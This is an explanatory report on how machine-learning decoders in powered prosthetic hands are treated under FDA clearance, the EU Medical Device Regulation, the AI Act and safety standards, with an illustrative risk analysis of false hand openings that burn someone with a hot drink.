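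These rules apply to changes the company makes. When a wearer recalibrates the hand by recording new contractions, the decoder's learned values change but the company's software stays the same. The clearances for Sense, Gen2, Myo Plus and myosmart all describe calibration by the wearer as a normal function. The FDA therefore probably clears the calibration procedure together with the decoders it may produce. Otherwise, a wearer who recalibrated because of sweat would need a regulatory decision before using the hand again.

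| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The wearer recalibrates with the supplied app | Normal use of the cleared device |
| The company replaces its classifier with a neural network | New 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it |
| The company adds a decoder trained on other people's signals | The same |
| The company adds a function that lets the decoder keep learning during use | The same; a plan could set limits on what the decoder may change |

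A change plan would be most useful for a decoder that keeps learning during use. The 2024 guidance allows changes that differ between patients, so a company could write safeguards into its plan, such as a limit on how far each decision boundary may move. For ordinary recalibration, the policy applies to the wearer's decoder only indirectly, through the evidence the company submits about its procedure.

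That evidence should cover many calibrations, including poor ones. If 20 people each calibrated the controller five times, the company would have 100 decoders to test. If 95 of them kept the hand closed while the wearer moved the arm and five let it open, a company that tested only one would have a 95% chance of recording a pass. Yet someone who recalibrated every day would get a faulty decoder about once every three weeks.

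## European law, technical standards and a worked hazard analysis

In the European Union, a manufacturer can sell a powered hand with a learned decoder without any outside organization reviewing it first. This is because the EU classifies devices largely by how they act on the body, and does not take into account how often a device might misread its user. In the United States, the FDA reviews learned controllers but not most of the hands they drive.

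### Why a powered hand is in the lowest class

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. From class IIa upwards, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check manufacturers' evidence. Class I devices need a notified body only if they are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments.

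Rule 1 places every non-invasive device in class I unless another rule applies. A hand with electrodes on the skin is non-invasive, but it runs on a battery, so the rules for active devices also apply. Rule 9 is the most likely to move it to a higher class. It puts active therapeutic devices in class IIa if they administer energy to the body or exchange energy with it. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2021-24* (2021), guidance from a committee of national authorities, defines active therapeutic devices broadly enough to include any powered device that replaces a biological function to alleviate a disability. A powered hand fits that definition, so its class depends on whether it administers or exchanges energy in this way.

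A powered hand's motors transfer energy to the object it grips, such as a cup, and its electrodes only pick up voltages that the muscles already produce. The guidance's examples for class IIa include muscle stimulators and hearing aids, which deliver energy to the body. Rule 13 puts devices that no other rule covers in class I. The examples there include electric wheelchairs and patient hoists, which can injure someone but do not treat the body with energy. A powered hand has more in common with an electric wheelchair than with a muscle stimulator or hearing aid.

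Össur, which makes the i-limb hands used in the home trials, reads the rules this way. Its *Declaration of Conformity* (2026), signed on 28 May 2026, lists several i-limb models in class I. The company issued the declaration under its "sole responsibility", so it is evidence of how a large manufacturer classifies its hands, not a ruling by an authority.

Others have read similar rules differently. Swisswuff.ch's blog post *CE marking or norm in relation to components for prosthetic arms* suggested that, under the older European directive, such arms might count as exchanging energy with the wearer and so belong in class IIa. Medsafe's *Medical Device Details* (2023), from New Zealand's register, lists Össur's motorised knee in class IIa, while the European declaration puts the company's Power Knee in class I. However, New Zealand applies its own law, and the argument about energy is stronger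 for a motorised knee than for a hand because the knee helps to lift the wearer's body. QbD Group's *MDCG 2021-24 Rev. 1* reports that a later version of the guidance changed the table for Rule 9, among others, but does not name Rule 13.

Software that drives a device falls in the same class as that device, so the decoder takes the class of the hand, whether it is a simple LDA classifier or a large neural network. Rule 11, which puts much medical software in class IIa or higher, covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, whereas a decoder sends commands to motors.

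Class I manufacturers must still reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, evaluate the clinical evidence, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. But the regulation requires a clinical investigation before sale only for implants and class III devices, with some exceptions. Class I manufacturers must also keep a report on experience after sale, which authorities, but not the public, can request. An inspector investigating an accident may therefore be the first outsider to read the evidence on false activations.

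A buyer can check whether a notified body took part by looking for its four-digit number beside the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets European rules. A quality management certificate, such as the ISO 13485 certificate on TASKA Prosthetics' *Compliance* page, covers the company's procedures, not how often its hand opens by mistake.

### When the AI Act treats a decoder as high-risk

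The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A learned decoder very probably counts as an AI system, since it infers from its input which command to issue. Under Article 6(1), an AI system in a medical device is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of the device, or is itself a medical device.
- The device must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, which for medical devices means a notified body.

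A decoder meets the first condition. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, states that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A decoder failure can do that, for example by making the hand drop hot coffee. The amendments exclude systems used solely for matters such as user assistance or convenience, provided they have nothing to do with safety. A manufacturer might try to describe a decoder that way, but the risk of injury means it does not fit the exclusion.

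The second condition fails for an ordinary class I hand. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which the EU's AI Board also endorsed, has a table that lists ordinary class I devices as not high-risk and devices in class IIa and above as fulfilling the conditions. The device class determines the AI Act status, not the reverse. A decoder can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even though its failure counts in law as a possible cause of injury.

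The law firm Osborne Clarke argues that a manufacturer of class I software cannot use self-certification to show that the software is not high-risk. It points to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), which treat some self-assessments based on official standards as equivalent to a third-party assessment. The coordination group's reading fits the Act better, because the Act refers to products that are *required* to undergo third-party assessment, and an ordinary class I device never needs one. Neither document is binding. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

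The strictest applicable rule decides the class, so a feature unrelated to the decoder can change the decoder's status under both laws. The table gives the likely outcome for three designs, based on the classification rules and the examples in the guidance.

| Design | Likely device class | Notified body | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned decoder with electrodes on the skin | I | No | No |
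| The same hand, with electrical stimulation of the skin to provide a sense of touch | IIa | Yes | Yes |
| A decoder that reads electrodes implanted for years | IIb or III for the implanted system | Yes | Yes |

Even if the first two hands used the same decoder and dropped cups equally often, only the maker of the second would have to satisfy the high-risk rules, which include requirements for automatic event logs, training data that represent the intended users, and human oversight. The Act also requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, but the manufacturer could choose to report offline accuracy.

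### Dates and pending changes

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to any medical device. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A model already on sale by the new date can stay on sale without meeting the rules unless its design changes significantly. The amendments do not address recalibration by a wearer, but it would be strange to treat it as a design change when the manufacturer has changed nothing.

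Two further changes could reduce the duties of manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit the overlapping duties. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising the device rules and moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act's product list, but the proposal had not been adopted a year later. Hardly any of the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in that part, and requirements for AI have to come through the product's own legislation. The July amendments moved machinery to that part but left medical devices where they were.

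None of this has much effect on an ordinary class I hand. Its main legal test is still whether the manufacturer has reduced the risks as far as possible, and manufacturers usually show this by following technical standards.

### What the standards require

The five main standards describe how a manufacturer should choose, document and test limits, but none of them sets a maximum decoding error or controller delay.

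ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists the hazards, traces the events by which each could injure someone, estimates the risk and compares it with criteria the manufacturer set in advance. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. It must then check whether each measure works and whether it has created a new risk.

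IEC 60601-1 covers electrical medical equipment. It requires protection against shocks and burns, and it also requires the manufacturer to identify the device's essential performance, meaning any clinical function whose loss or degradation beyond stated limits would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer sets those limits and could specify, for instance, that a closed hand may open no more than once in 300 arm movements, or that it must begin to release within 0.3 seconds of a clear "open" contraction.

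The manufacturer's definition of essential performance also affects other tests. Ottobock's instructions for Myo Plus list tests of immunity to radio interference, including one at 28 volts per metre, which represents a two-way radio of about 1.8 watts held 30 centimetres away. In tests of this kind, equipment has to remain safe and maintain its essential performance. If the manufacturer has defined keeping a grip as essential performance, a hand that opens when the transmitter comes on fails the test. Otherwise, the opening may not count as a failure.

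IEC 62304 governs how a company develops and maintains medical software. It has three safety classes, A to C, based on the worst injury the software could contribute to, allowing for safeguards outside the software. A release button might lower the class for a hand that fails to let go, but it would not prevent a false "open". Since a scald can be serious, a cautious manufacturer would choose class C, which requires a detailed design for each software unit. The company also has to keep track of known faults in software it did not write, such as a machine-learning library.

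This process finds programming errors, but code that passes can still misclassify a particular wearer's signals after recalibration. The same is true of the software checks in the DEKA Arm rule.

IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, requires human factors tests like those the FDA requires for the DEKA Arm. Calibration is an obvious task to test. Wearers may contract their muscles too late or calibrate sitting down before a day spent standing, and some will accept a poor result because they are in a hurry. But the standard's definition of a use error excludes device malfunctions. If a wearer calibrates correctly, then leans on a door and the hand drops a cup, the cause is neither a use error nor a programming error. A company that relied only on the usability and software standards could overlook this hazard, which has to appear in the risk analysis under ISO 14971.

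ISO 22523, the standard written specifically for artificial limbs, is the least useful for decoders. It dates from 2006, eleven years before the FDA cleared Coapt's first learned controller. It covers external prostheses and orthoses of all kinds, with requirements for strength, materials, risk and the information supplied to users, but a hand can meet the strength and materials requirements and still misinterpret the movement its wearer intends.

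### Guidance on machine learning

AAMI TIR34971, a guide from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (2023), applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the standard's process but adds hazards for the manufacturer to consider, including unrepresentative training data, users who trust the system too much, and systems that change after sale. All three matter for a prosthetic hand. For example, calibration data recorded in one posture do not represent a day's use, and a wearer who has had no trouble for a month may trust the hand enough to start carrying hot drinks.

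The Medical Device Coordination Group recommends that training and test data reflect the patients, the intended environment and the measurement conditions. It also advises manufacturers to look for groups in which a model performs worse. For a decoder, one such group could be people with loose sockets. This advice accompanies the rules for high-risk systems, but a class I manufacturer would do well to follow it.

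Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. One principle focuses on the performance of the "human-AI team", which supports using closed-loop tests over offline accuracy to evaluate prosthetic hands. Like the other guidance, the principles set no numerical threshold for a decoder.

### From a false command to a burn

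A manufacturer therefore has to work out an acceptable error rate from the harm it could cause. The following analysis does this for a single hazard, a false "open" while the hand is holding a hot drink. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

Suppose the decoder issues two false "open" commands per hour of wear. One in ten lasts long enough to open the fingers, which in the earlier example of a fast hand took about 200 milliseconds. The wearer holds a hot drink in the prosthetic hand for about five minutes of an eight-hour day, or 1% of the time. One in ten dropped drinks burns somebody. The rest miss everyone, have a lid or have cooled down. Then

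burns per hour = 2 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0002

The table gives the yearly totals for eight hours of wear a day.

| Event | Share of the previous row | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| False "open" command | | 5,840 |
| The fingers open | 10% | 584 |
| The hand is holding a hot drink | 1% | 5.8 |
| Someone is burned | 10% | 0.58 |

The wearer would cause a burn about once every 21 months, but the decoder's accuracy might still look excellent. At 40 decisions a second, the decoder makes 144,000 an hour. If each false command lasted 100 milliseconds on average, only eight of these would be false "open" decisions, or about one in 18,000.

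Each share has to be conditional on the row above it. Using 1% for the hot drink assumes that false commands are no more common while the wearer is carrying one. They may be more common, because people often open doors while carrying a drink across a room, and the weight of a full cup pulls on the socket. If false openings were three times as frequent under those conditions, the result would be 1.75 burns a year.

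### Adding a safeguard

Now suppose the manufacturer requires an "open" command to persist for an extra 0.3 seconds before the fingers move whenever the motor current shows that the hand is gripping something. This rule needs no confidence score. Assume it reduces the share of false commands that open the fingers from 10% to 2%. The remaining 2% come from long-lasting errors, such as those caused by a shifted electrode.

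burns per year = 5,840 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.12

That is one burn in eight or nine years, a reduction of 80%. But the rule also delays every intended release, so under ISO 14971 the manufacturer has to look for harm that the delay might cause. Suppose the hand closes on someone's fingers ten times a year, and the wearer fails to release them promptly in 5% of these cases without the rule and 15% with it. If one slow release in five leaves a bruise, the number of bruises rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The rule prevents 0.47 burns a year and causes 0.2 bruises, which is worthwhile if burns are usually worse. A release button would reduce the number of bruises, because the wearer could use it to skip the delay.

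A warning against carrying hot drinks would also reduce the risk. If half of all wearers followed it, the average number of burns would halve, but those who ignored it would face the same risk as before. A manufacturer should therefore provide both the safeguard and the warning.

Another possible measure is to reduce false commands at the source. According to *myosmart plus*, Ottobock's product page for one of its controllers, the app can record accidental muscle signals to help prevent unintended movements. In this analysis, cutting false commands from two an hour to one would halve the burns, with or without the delay. A manufacturer would have to measure the app's actual effect, preferably with signals that the wearer had not recorded in it.

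Whether 0.12 burns per wearer per year is acceptable depends on the criterion and on how severe the burns are. If one in 20 needs medical treatment, each wearer can expect such a burn about once in 170 years, and 1,000 wearers would have about six a year in total. A company that considers only the individual could call the risk negligible, while a regulator would see a recurring injury with a known cause.

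### Which inputs come from evidence

Existing studies provide a good estimate for only one of the five inputs, the hours of wear.

| Input | Invented value | What existing studies provide |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of wear | 2,920 a year | Measured for one week: a median of 46 hours, equal to about 2,400 a year, with a range from 3 to 107 hours a week |
| False "open" commands | 2 an hour | No hourly rate from daily use. With conventional hands in the wearers' own sockets, the hand moved by itself in 11.7% of arm movements |
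| Share that opens the fingers | 10% | Errors tend to come in runs, and conventional hands took 240 milliseconds to start opening from fully closed. No figures for how long false commands last at home |
| Share while holding a hot drink | 1% | None; a guess |
| Share that burns someone | 10% | None; a guess |

The 11.7% figure from Chadwell and colleagues allows a rough check of the first guess. At that rate, two unwanted movements an hour would correspond to 17 large arm movements an hour, which is plausible for an active wearer. But the figure includes hands that closed by mistake, and it comes from direct control. The only study that had a wearer log decoder errors at home could not record false activations correctly.

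Suppose each of the four uncertain inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel out, which leaves a typical factor of about nine:

3^√4 = 9

The estimate is 0.58 burns a year, but the true rate could then easily be anywhere from one burn in 15 years to five a year. Presenting the estimate in a safety file as a measured value would be a mistake.

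The comparison between designs is much more reliable. If the delay removes 80% of the false openings, it removes 80% of the burns, whether people drink one cup of coffee a day or six. This assumes that false commands last as long when the hand is holding a drink as they do at other times. The manufacturer can therefore choose between two safeguards without knowing how many spilled drinks cause burns.

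False openings are the first thing to measure, because they are far more common than burns. A trial to confirm directly that burns occur no more than 0.12 times a year would need about 75,000 hours of wear without one. At two false openings an hour, 50 hours of observation would produce about 100 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% and to see how many last longer than 200 milliseconds. To be able to tell which openings are unintended, the manufacturer could ask 25 people to spend two hours each doing ordinary tasks with the prosthetic hand closed around an empty cup, under instructions not to let go.
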